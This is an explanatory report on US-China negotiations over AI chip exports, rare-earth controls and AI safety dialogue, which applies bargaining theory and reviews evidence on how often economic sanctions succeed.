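# Bargaining leverage and concessions in US-China negotiations on frontier AI governance

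## What are Washington and Beijing bargaining over?

The United States and China have the world's two leading AI industries, and since 2025 their governments have bargained over the technology as part of wider trade talks. They disagree over how much computing power Chinese companies may buy or rent, the export rules that set the limit, and the safety of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). The dispute over chips began in October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced processors to China. Beijing later restricted exports of minerals that American manufacturers need. In autumn 2025, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce that suspended tariffs and export controls on both sides and now runs to 10 January 2027.

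### Chips, compute and licences

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers. During training, a computer processes enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjusts these numbers a little at each step to improve the model's outputs. The arithmetic is simple, but an ordinary processor, which handles a few operations at a time, would take far too long to do it all. An AI chip handles thousands at once. Much of the argument between Washington and Beijing is about chips designed by one American company, Nvidia. In rising order of capability, these are the H20, the H200 and the Blackwell series.

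Compute is the processing power used to train AI models and run them for users. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary of a January 2025 US rule by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes large clusters of advanced chips as necessary to train the most advanced models. A developer with less compute can still do good work with better methods or data, but it can test fewer ideas and serve fewer customers.

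A developer can rent machines in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet without owning the chips, which export lawyers call remote access. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that renting abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. These are estimates of a partly hidden trade, but they explain why rented machines now matter in the talks almost as much as shipped chips.

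Where American rules require a licence to sell a product abroad, the exporter must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, before shipping. BIS decides under a stated review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal. Under "case-by-case review", BIS weighs each application on its merits. A change of policy can therefore allow or block a trade even if the licence requirement doesn't change. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions. For example, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and the recipient must screen its own customers so that barred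 parties cannot use the chips remotely.

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs a licensing system too, and uses it for minerals.

### What each government wants

Washington's first stated aim on compute was military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced limits on China's ability to buy or make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". DIGITIMES reported that Thea Rozman Kendler, then an assistant secretary of commerce, also spoke of surveillance of Chinese citizens. According to the law firm Thompson Hine's client briefing, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials presented AI that year as one use of advanced computing, alongside supercomputers.

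By 2026 officials were also giving a broader reason, to stay ahead in AI itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that the H200 was currently the most advanced chip China could buy, under licence, and that remote access "has been curtailed". Trump has suggested that China might be allowed to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

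It is harder to say what Beijing wants. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) quotes a MOFCOM spokesperson as saying in June that China had "consistently opposed" American abuse of export controls, and calling on Washington to stop its discriminatory measures. Yet Bessent also reported "a paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips. He has an interest in saying that American limits don't hurt American sales. If he is right, though, the Chinese government is protesting against a limit on access while Chinese companies leave much of the permitted access unused.

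The export rules are a separate dispute because Beijing objects to their reach as well as their effect on supply. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, and for most such shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), China's foreign ministry called this "long-arm jurisdiction", its phrase for American law that reaches into other countries' dealings. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that MOFCOM had threatened countermeasures if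 Washington persisted.

The United States has a similar complaint about Chinese rules. After the September summit in Washington, the White House said the two sides were still working on supplies of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and other parts. China dominates the supply of these metals. The goal, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, was for shipments to "return to appropriate levels".

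Washington and Beijing began bargaining over model safety later than over chips. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance together, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By November, Xi was asking both countries to keep AI under human control at all times.

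Trump has been wary of anything that might slow American companies. In September he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and said of American AI that he was "not looking to open it up" to China. In Shenzhen two months later he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent has described limited cooperation, in which the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Both governments have also agreed to hold an AI dialogue and to set up an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but none of these measures limits what companies in either country may build.

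Observers offer opposite guesses about why Washington wants such talks. Chinese state media and commentators said in July that the Americans feared losing the AI race, Asia Times reported. Trump claims a lead of "at least a year", and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks this confidence gives him room to approve the discussions.

### Who negotiates

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The large announcements have come from these meetings. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the real value of frequent summits is in building working arrangements that can settle disputes without the two presidents. The two countries are still some way from having such arrangements.

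Most of the preparatory work falls to Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, China's lead official for economic talks with the United States. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, negotiates alongside Bessent. This group extended the truce after talks in New York on 20 September and in Washington on 23 September. The Straits Times' *US Treasury chief says to extend China trade truce until January* reports that the two governments also discussed a mechanism for reporting AI incidents. The officials who negotiate tariffs are therefore also involved in AI safety.

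The two governments' accounts of the same conversation can differ a good deal. After a video call on 6 November, China's published account recorded "serious concern" over recent American restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). In the US Treasury's account, Bessent demanded that China carry out its Busan commitments fully and immediately, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Presses China's He Lifeng on Full, Immediate Implementation of Busan Arrangement* (2026). Neither account specified which actions caused the concern.

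A Board of Trade, which the leaders agreed on in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. It covers non-sensitive goods and is separate from the Board of Investment, according to Financial News (2026). Advanced chips presumably fall outside the Board of Trade's remit because both governments treat them as a security issue.

MOFCOM takes part in the trade talks and also runs China's export controls. On the American side, Bessent leads the talks, but the Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, writes the rules being negotiated. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November Bessent publicly complained that the department was slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. He played down the disagreement after the Shenzhen summit. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the Chinese see an internal fight and "don't really know who they can talk to". A promise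 from Bessent is worth less to Beijing if another department can write a rule that contradicts it.

### Four kinds of concession

A concession is a change in a government's action or stated position towards what the other side wants, even if the change is small or made for other reasons. A concession's form affects how much the government gives up and how easily it can reverse the change.

The most definite form of concession is to withdraw a measure. BIS did this in November 2026 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that it had already declined to enforce. The withdrawal is a poor example of a favour to Beijing, because BIS put the new curbs on remote access in the same document. But it shows that officials who withdraw a rule must defend the decision at home, and that a successor who wants the rule back has to write it again. This can be done quickly,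 since the November rule took effect on the day it was published, with public comments to follow. Trade in the meantime is harder to undo, because chips that have reached China under a looser rule stay there.

Suspending a measure gives up less than repealing it. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and defence systems. MOFCOM suspended the ban in November 2025 and has now extended the suspension by two months. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund stressed that this was "not an elimination of China's export-control regime", since general licensing remains, as does a ban on exports to American military users. A suspension also ends without a new decision. The Straits Times noted that if MOFCOM had let it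 expire, Beijing could have retaliated without announcing any new restriction. A government that suspends a measure for two months can also offer the same concession again when that period ends.

Sometimes a government refrains from imposing a new measure. Trump put off chip limits tougher than those in the remote-access rule before he flew to Shenzhen in November, according to American press reports that CNA cited. "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there," he said when reporters asked about the divisions in his administration. Such restraint needs no published decision and carries little political risk at home, but it can end at any time. A rule that never appeared may also never have been close to appearing, which makes the restraint hard to assess for Beijing and anyone else weighing the evidence.

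Agreeing to talk is the smallest concession. In May 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that in September they agreed to establish one, with the next round in November. Two summits thus produced much the same promise, which either side can let lapse by not setting a date. Talks can still produce firmer commitments, but for the incident channel the two sides would have to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

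### The calendar in early December 2026

Because the truce consists largely of suspensions, its expiry dates set the timetable for bargaining. Tensions have been high as those dates approach. In late November the Trump administration announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. The tariff is in line with what the two governments had agreed, but Washington warned that it could double the rate if talks collapse, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. On 30 November China put export controls on certain advanced robots and their parts, and hours later three US departments and agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China.

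The next dates are these:

- **14–15 December:** the G20 summit at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. Trump has said that Xi will attend, Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reported on 5 December. The two men expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year there.
- **10 January 2027:** the end of the truce, including tariff relief and China's pause on its additional rare-earth controls. A new Congress, with Democrats in control of both chambers, convenes the same month.
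- **27 January 2027:** the end of China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States.

The status of one American measure, the Affiliates Rule, is less clear. In September 2025, the rule extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on US restricted lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it under the truce, with the suspension set to end on 9 November 2026 "absent a future extension". After the Shenzhen summit, CNA still listed the rule among the measures the two sides had shelved, which suggests that it has not come back into force.

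The minerals deadline falls 17 days after the truce deadline. If the truce lapses on 10 January, Beijing can see what Washington does next before it has to decide whether to continue gallium shipments.

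## What gives one side leverage over the other?

The value of those 17 days to Beijing depends on what each government loses while there is no agreement and how long it can bear the loss. Economists have modelled this kind of problem since 1950. Political scientists later added factors that matter more between states than between a buyer and a seller, such as one country's control of a supply or a legislature's power to reject a deal. Leverage is the ability to make the other side prefer conceding to holding out. Theories disagree about where it comes from, and each implies a prediction that can be tested against the history of the US-China talks.

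### What a deadlock costs each side

*The Bargaining Problem* (1950), by the mathematician John Nash, set out the standard model of bargaining. Two people can gain by cooperating but must first agree on how to share the gain. Each has a disagreement payoff, which is what he gets while there is no agreement. Nash set some conditions for a rational settlement. The two wouldn't choose an agreement if another was better for both. If their positions were identical, they would gain equally. Removing options they wouldn't have chosen anyway wouldn't change their choice, and neither would changing the units in which either measures his gains. Nash proved that the only agreement that meets these conditions is the one with the largest product of the two gains, each measured from that person's disagreement payoff.

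When both sides value things in a common unit such as money, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half the remaining surplus. Suppose there are 10 units to share and each side would have 2 without a deal. Six units remain, so each side adds 3 to its 2 and gets 5. The product of the gains is 3 × 3 = 9, while a split of 6 to 4 would give only 4 × 2 = 8. If one side's disagreement payoff rises to 4, four units remain and the split becomes 6 to 4. That side gains a unit because it would do better without a deal, even though the two sides reach one.

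Lowering the other side's payoff works just as well. If it falls from 2 to 0, the split is again 6 to 4. If both payoffs fall to 0, the split stays at 5 each, because only the difference between them matters. A government can therefore gain from a measure that hurts its own companies if it hurts the other country more. An export control that lowers the target's payoff by 3 units and the imposing country's by 1 shifts one unit of the final deal to the country imposing it. This is the basic argument for using export controls as a bargaining tool.

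Nash's 1950 paper leaves out such measures because it assumes that neither person can affect the other's well-being without his consent. Nash included them in a 1953 version. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes that version, in which each side first makes a binding threat about what it will do if the talks fail. Together the threats determine the disagreement payoffs, and the sides then share the surplus as before.

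If Washington and Beijing bargain in this way, the terms should shift whenever a shortage begins to hurt one of them more than the other, even while talks continue. American concessions should grow after a mineral shortage reaches American factories and shrink once other supplies arrive. A round of tariffs that hurts both countries equally should leave the terms unchanged.

### Walking away from the table

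An outside option is what a side gets if it leaves the talks for an alternative. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) objected that economists had often treated outside options as disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula. They argued that an outside option does not affect the final deal unless the bargainer would take it.

Suppose an even split gives each side 5, and one side could get 4 elsewhere. Its threat to leave isn't credible, because it would lose 1 by leaving, so the other side can keep offering 5. If it could get 6 elsewhere, the other side would have to offer 6 to keep it, but would have no reason to offer more. In the experiment, this prediction performed well against the conventional one.

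The table shows how much the type of alternative matters. The other side's disagreement payoff is 2 throughout, and the first side's is also 2 in the last column.

| Value of the first side's alternative | Its share if it has the alternative during a deadlock | Its share if it must end the talks to take the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 |

A supply cut-off belongs in the middle column because it resembles a strike. In their survey of bargaining models, Binmore and colleagues recommend that for a strike, one use what the two parties receive while it lasts. A country short of magnets endures the shortage while its negotiators keep meeting, and stockpiles and substitutes make the wait easier. Walking away belongs in the last column. For example, Beijing could decide to give up American chips for good, or Washington could let the truce lapse and not seek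 another.

Chinese-made chips make a deadlock easier for China to bear while its companies can still switch back to American ones. A company that runs its models on domestic chips this month can still buy H200s next month. Once it has rewritten its software and built data centres around the domestic chips, switching back is expensive, and choosing them begins to look more like walking away from the negotiations. If Bessent is right that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, many of them may already prefer domestic chips. Offering to license H200 sales would then give Washington very little leverage.

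The two models imply different patterns over time. If a side's alternative to a deal works as a disagreement payoff, each improvement in it should bring that side slightly better terms. If it works as an outside option, improvements should change nothing for years, until the alternative is better than the current offer. The other side should then either improve its offer sharply or lose the deal.

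The outside-option result depends on the rules of the negotiation. In the standard version, a bargainer can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Avner Shaked, an economist whose work Binmore and colleagues discuss, found that several outcomes become possible if a bargainer can instead leave as soon as the other side refuses his own offer. In some of these outcomes, the threat "this is my last offer" works. Governments that can publish a new restriction at any time may be closer to Shaked's version than to the standard one.

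### Patience

Nash's solution identifies a settlement but does not describe how the parties reach it. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled the haggling. One side proposes a division, the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer, and the two can alternate offers indefinitely. Each side values an agreement less the later it comes. If a side's patience, written δ, is 0.9, an agreement reached one round later is worth 90% as much to that side as the same agreement now.

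The first proposer has to offer the other side just enough to make waiting pointless. The other side, if it refuses, becomes the proposer in the next round, but by then its prize has shrunk by its own δ. Let x be the share that the first side gets when it proposes and y the share that the second side gets when it proposes. Then x = 1 − δ₂y, and by the same reasoning y = 1 − δ₁x. Solving the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

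x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If each side loses 10% of a deal's value with every round of delay, the first proposer gets 53% of the total, slightly more than half because it moves first. If the other side loses only 5% per round, the first proposer's share drops to 34% and the other side gets almost two-thirds. Moving first matters less as the time between offers shortens, but the more patient side keeps its advantage.

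The exact result depends on the form that losses from delay take. If each side loses a fixed amount per round and the first proposer loses less, the first proposer gets everything, even if the difference is tiny. If both lose the same amount, many outcomes are possible, and some involve refusals and delay.

Negotiators may settle because they dislike waiting or because they fear the talks will break down. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares these two motives. Fear of breakdown can cancel much of the advantage of patience. In a later survey, Binmore and colleagues explain that the two sides' bargaining power approaches equality when the risk that an outside event will end the talks is large compared with the sides' impatience. A patient government gains little from waiting if a military incident or a court ruling could destroy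 the deal in the meantime.

For the US-China talks, the model implies that the government hurt more by delay should concede more. One way to check this is to see whether that government makes concessions before dates that matter to it in particular, such as an election or the day a stockpile runs out, and hardens its position afterward.

Rubinstein's model does not explain, however, why Washington and Beijing have made temporary truces and extended them. In its main case, both sides can work out the answer at the start and therefore agree at once. One reason for the truces may be that the two governments can make the deadlock more or less painful as they go along, by adding or suspending controls. Busch and Wen's *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (1995) added choices of this kind to Rubinstein's model and found that it can have more than one equilibrium, meaning more than one outcome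 consistent with rational play. In that setting the formula no longer gives a unique division, though it may still help to know which side is in more of a hurry.

### Dependence and chokepoints

The bargaining models take the payoffs as given. Theories of dependence are meant to explain why a deadlock hurts one country more than another. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that trade gives a country influence because it can interrupt the trade, and that it has the most influence over partners that would find it hardest to replace it as a supplier or customer. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye developed the idea in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), arguing that power comes from asymmetry in how much two countries need a trade. The country that needs it less has the advantage.

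This sort of dependence is better judged by how long the buyer would take to find a substitute, and what it would lose until then, than by the value of the trade. Losing the only supplier of a cheap metal can stop a production line, while losing one of ten suppliers of an expensive product may do little harm. The seller's losses also matter, since it gives up revenue and may lose the customer permanently. If asymmetric dependence drives concessions, a country should concede most when it has just lost a supply and has no replacement. Its concessions should shrink as new mines, factories or designs come into use, even if the other side doesn't change its controls.

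Keohane and Nye thought about dependence mainly between pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, look at networks instead. They argue that companies seeking efficiency send more and more of their business through a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can then cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage that an actor gains from its position in a network.

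Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions. Around 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank without access had few practical alternatives. Nobody designed SWIFT as a weapon. Banks joined because other banks had joined, which also made it hard to leave.

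To control a hub on its territory, a government needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies that run the hub. The United States, working with its allies, could shut others out of financial messaging. It had a similarly central position in the internet but lacked the institutions to make American internet companies cut other countries off. It could still watch the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and they add that such information is useful in negotiations. An export licensing office presumably gets similar information from its applicants, who have to explain what they want to ship and to whom.

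BIS and MOFCOM are the kind of agencies the theory requires. The American rule on remote access also applies to data centres in third countries, and this geographical reach distinguishes a chokepoint from ordinary dependence. We should therefore see companies in countries outside the talks changing their business to comply with one government's rules. If they can ignore the rules and buy elsewhere, the country that imposed them is only a large supplier and does not control a chokepoint.

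Scholars dispute how long such power lasts. Keohane and Nye expected networks to become less lopsided as new connections filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that central hubs tend to attract still more business, so the imbalance endures. They accept, though, that some markets have no hub, such as oil, which has too many sellers for one government to control. They also accept that countries respond to pressure by looking for ways around it. Washington's initial decision to cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from global supply chains appears to have prompted Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Using a chokepoint thus gives the target a reason to build alternatives, so a second use of the same control should win less than the first, at least if the target has had time to build them.

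### Threats and commitments

A government with a strong control still has to persuade the other side that it will use that control. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling treated bargaining largely as a contest to make commitments, meaning irreversible actions that limit one's own later choices. If one side could bind itself to accept no less than 8 units out of 10, the other side would do best to take the remaining 2.

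Commitments like this are hard to make. Binmore and colleagues share Schelling's doubts about them, noting that an opponent can dismiss a threat unless carrying it out would be in the threatening side's interest when the time comes. Washington's warning that it could double its planned tariff faces this difficulty. American importers would pay the higher rate at the border, so Beijing has to judge whether the president would accept the complaints at home.

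A government can make a threat more believable by starting to carry it out, or by arranging for it to take effect unless someone acts to stop it. The suspensions in the trade truce work the second way. China's ban on gallium exports, for example, returns by default when its suspension ends. This commitment is fairly weak, though, because MOFCOM can extend the suspension again by issuing a short notice.

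Commitments can also fail for both sides at once. If each government binds itself to demand 6 of the 10 units, no deal can satisfy both. The economist Vincent Crawford studied a version in which either side can back down but faces a penalty for doing so, and neither knows beforehand how large the penalty will be. According to Binmore and colleagues, he found that deadlock can occur, and that raising the penalty doesn't necessarily make it less likely. Bigger stakes may therefore not frighten both sides into agreement.

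Schelling's argument implies that governments are likely to concede to threats that are already taking effect or will do so by default. A threat is unlikely to win much if carrying it out would hurt the country making it and that country can drop it without embarrassment. If governments regularly conceded to such threats, that would count against the theory.

### Limits at home

A negotiator can make a commitment believable by depending on somebody else's approval. Schelling wrote that a negotiator's power often rests "on a manifest inability to make concessions and meet demands". *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) built a theory around this observation. In it, a national leader negotiates at two tables, one with foreign governments and one with political forces at home, and a deal has to be acceptable at both.

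The win-set is the range of agreements that a government could get approved at home. Suppose that Washington and Beijing are again dividing 10 units, and that each could win domestic approval for any deal that gives it at least 3. The American share can then be anything from 3 to 7. If opponents in Washington raise the American minimum to 6, only an American share from 6 to 7 will pass in both capitals. The American negotiator is now weaker at home, but every deal still possible favors the United States. If the opponents raise the minimum to 8, no deal is possible.

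A negotiator who needs approval at home for any deal can extract more concessions, up to the point where the talks fail. In Putnam's example, the American Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians during the Panama Canal talks that any treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. The tactic works only if the other side believes in the constraint, and negotiators have good reason to exaggerate it.

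Putnam counts as approval any decision at home that is needed to endorse a deal or put it into effect, whether it is made by a legislature, an agency, an interest group or the armed forces. In 1930, the Japanese military had a special role in approving a naval treaty. The idea therefore applies to China too, though foreigners will find it much harder to see who could block a deal there. In the United States, it applies to licence decisions that never reach the Senate.

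A small win-set also makes promises less reliable. Putnam distinguishes a government that chooses to break its word from one whose negotiator cannot deliver, which he calls involuntary defection. The other government may be unable to tell which has happened, and this adds to the difficulty that the split between the Treasury and the Commerce Department already creates for Beijing.

Division at home can also widen the range of possible deals. Putnam imagines a country choosing between deal A, deal B and no deal. Of its voters, 45% would accept only A, another 45% would accept only B, and the last 10% would accept either. Each deal would win 55% in a vote against no deal, so the negotiator can sign either one. If the first group made up 90% of voters, only A would pass. A government split over chip sales could thus have more room to bargain than one united behind a ban.

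People at home who would lose little without an agreement have less reason to support one, which shrinks the win-set, the range of agreements that could win domestic approval. Putnam therefore expects more self-sufficient countries to make fewer agreements and to drive harder bargains in those they do make. Publicity can also shrink the win-set when it draws in groups that would lose little without an agreement.

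One way to test whether opposition at home gives a negotiator leverage is to see whether the other government lowers its demands when that opposition visibly grows and a deal is still possible. If it keeps its demands unchanged, either it doesn't believe the negotiator is constrained or it fears that the weakened negotiator can no longer deliver what he promises.

### Where the models fit badly

Neither Washington nor Beijing fully knows the other's preferences, although Nash assumed that bargainers do. American officials can only estimate how many good chips Chinese factories will produce, and Beijing cannot be sure how much gallium or how many magnets American companies have stockpiled. Each side also has an interest in appearing well supplied.

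Mistaken estimates can prevent a deal that both sides would want. Suppose each side would have 4 units in a deadlock but believes the other would have 0. By Nash's rule, each expects 7 of the 10 units. The two demands add up to 14, and the talks stall, although an even split would leave both sides better off than the deadlock. Economists have used this kind of ignorance to explain why rational bargainers fail to agree. It also gives a government a reason to hold out for a while even when delay hurts it, since holding out may convince the other side that the government can withstand a deadlock.

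More fundamentally, there may be no surplus to divide. Nash considered only situations in which both people could gain. If Washington regards almost any increase in China's computing power as a loss to American security, it may judge itself worse off after a chip sale that benefits both economies. Pressure over minerals can't make such a sale mutually beneficial, but it can make deadlock so unpleasant that Washington prefers the sale.

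The talks also affect governments and companies that aren't taking part, such as Nvidia and the countries that host rented data centres. If a deal needs their consent, the two-player results may not hold. Binmore and colleagues describe a three-player version of Rubinstein's game, also by Shaked, in which all three must agree. In that game, any division can be a rational outcome if the players are reasonably patient.

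The models also mostly assume that the parties carry out whatever they sign. That is a large assumption for a bargain that links chip access to AI safety promises, because the US could stop shipments more easily than it could check whether the promises were being kept.

Finally, nobody can measure the payoffs in units, so the numbers in these examples show only which way a change should push the terms, not how many chips China could get for a shipment of rare earths. Even the direction may not show which theory is right. If Washington relaxed a chip rule a week before a Chinese mineral ban was due to return, the reason could be impatience, dependence or a believable threat.

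## How often does economic pressure win concessions, and how can the cause be shown?

A single episode like that can't show which explanation is right, but many past disputes might at least show how often pressure works. Since the 1980s, scholars have collected hundreds of cases in which one government cut off trade, aid or finance, or threatened to, in order to change another's policy. They call the government applying the pressure the "sender" and the other the "target". Their estimates of the success rate run from about 4% to almost 60%. Much of the spread comes from disagreement over which disputes to include and what counts as success.

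### What counts as a success

Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, who had both worked on sanctions at the US Treasury, started the best-known collection of sanctions cases in 1982. The third edition, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), covered 174 cases from 1914 to 2000. The success rate for sanctions in the collection has stayed at about a third.

The 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the country imposing sanctions got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A "somewhat successful" result (3) with a "modest" contribution from sanctions (3) therefore qualifies, while complete success (4) with a minor contribution (2) does not. The scale gives no credit for pleasing voters at home. An essay by the same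 team for Cato Unbound gave the example of President Reagan's sanctions after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, which may have satisfied public outrage but which officials hardly expected to change Soviet policy.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, the political scientist Robert Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 successes that the 1990 edition claimed among its 115 cases and accepted five. He attributed 18 to military force, including India's dispute with the state of Hyderabad, which Indian troops conquered in four days in 1948. In eight cases he found that the target had never made the concessions demanded. Six were trade disputes or otherwise not sanctions, and in three he could not determine the cause.

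Pape counts sanctions as successful only if the target conceded a significant part of what the sender wanted, the concession came after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no other explanation is more credible. The last condition leaves a lot to judgement. For example, Hufbauer and colleagues attributed the British and French retreat from Suez in 1956 to American economic pressure, while Pape attributed it to a Soviet nuclear threat.

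He also excludes trade disputes, on the grounds that a government in a trade dispute only has to work out which choice will make it richer. By his definition, an American threat against China over human rights is a sanction, but a threat over copyright is part of a trade war. He also sets apart strategic embargoes, which deny an adversary specific goods to hold back its military. They stay in place whatever the adversary does, so they aren't meant to win a concession.

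The American chip controls of October 2022 began as something close to a strategic embargo. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says they aimed to impair Chinese AI and supercomputing and prevent China from making its own advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. But governments now negotiate over export controls in trade deals, as CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* points out. Once Washington offers to relax a control in return for something, it makes sense to ask what the control has won. Its original purpose still matters, because officials who wanted to deny China the chips will be reluctant to trade the controls away.

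Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) took a more inclusive approach in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*. Their dataset, TIES, has 1,412 cases. Almost half are trade disputes, and in 567 cases the sender made a threat but never carried it out. They calculated the success rate under three definitions, first counting cases with an unknown or pending outcome as failures and then leaving them out.

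| What counts as success | Number of successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gave in, fully or partly | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| The target gave in, or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| The sender achieved more of its goals than the target did | 454 | 32% | 44% |

A negotiated settlement implies that the sender of the pressure also conceded something. The US-China truce of autumn 2025 looks like such a settlement. Both governments' pressure worked if we count settlements as successes, but it is doubtful that either's did if we count only cases where the target gave in.

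The people who scored the TIES cases on a ten-point scale often disagreed about how much each side had achieved, but they generally agreed about which side had done better. The US-China talks are likely to be similar, in that we can often tell which side gained more from an exchange but not how much more.

### The threats nobody has to carry out

A target that would rather concede than suffer a trade cut-off has good reason to concede before it starts. The sender then never imposes the cut-off, and researchers who study only imposed measures miss the success, which is called a selection effect.

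Suppose a government makes 100 threats, and 60 of the targets give in at once. The government carries out the other 40 threats, and 10 of those targets give in later. Pressure has worked 70 times out of 100, but someone looking only at the 40 threats that were carried out will find a success rate of 25%.

Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, looked for this effect in real disputes. Only five cases in the 1990 data from Hufbauer and colleagues ended at the threat stage, so he used 195 episodes in which the United States had pressed other countries over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules. American procedures in these areas require officials to make threats formally, which makes them easier to find. The US won significant concessions in 67% of the episodes where it only threatened sanctions, compared with 42% of those where it imposed them.

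The gap between threats and imposed sanctions was largest over labour standards, where 15 of 26 threats succeeded and none of the seven imposed sanctions did. In trade disputes, 56% of threats and 33% of imposed sanctions succeeded, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance on the usual tests. TIES shows a smaller gap overall. When settlements are counted as successes, threats alone succeeded in 262 of 567 cases (46%) and imposed sanctions in 314 of 845 (37%).

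Anyone who judges American and Chinese leverage from published rules may therefore underestimate it. The chip limits that Trump put off before the Shenzhen summit, for example, don't appear in any list of imposed controls. Drezner acknowledges that there is also a bias in the other direction, since governments may not make threats they expect to fail. His evidence comes from American demands on trade and regulation, and a government may give up a tariff more readily than a technology it considers vital to its security.

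### Rivals who expect another dispute

Averages also hide large differences between allies and adversaries. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) begins with two cases from the early 1990s. United Nations sanctions cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, but Saddam Hussein would not leave Kuwait until an American-led coalition drove him out. The United States also withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, a friendly government. This pressure played a part in an Israeli election, after which a new government agreed to stop building new settlements.

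Drezner's explanation is that a government that expects many more conflicts with the sender will put up with more pain to avoid conceding, because a concession now can give the sender something useful and give the government a reputation for yielding. The same expectation makes a sender readier to threaten a rival, even at some harm to itself. On this account, rivals will pressure each other often but gain little from it.

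The size of the concession also depends on how much each side would lose in a deadlock. Between rivals, Drezner (1998) predicts moderate concessions if the target would lose much more than the sender, and minor ones if the losses are similar. Between allies, he predicts significant concessions when the difference is large and no attempt at coercion when it is small. His statistical tests in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* found strong support for the argument.

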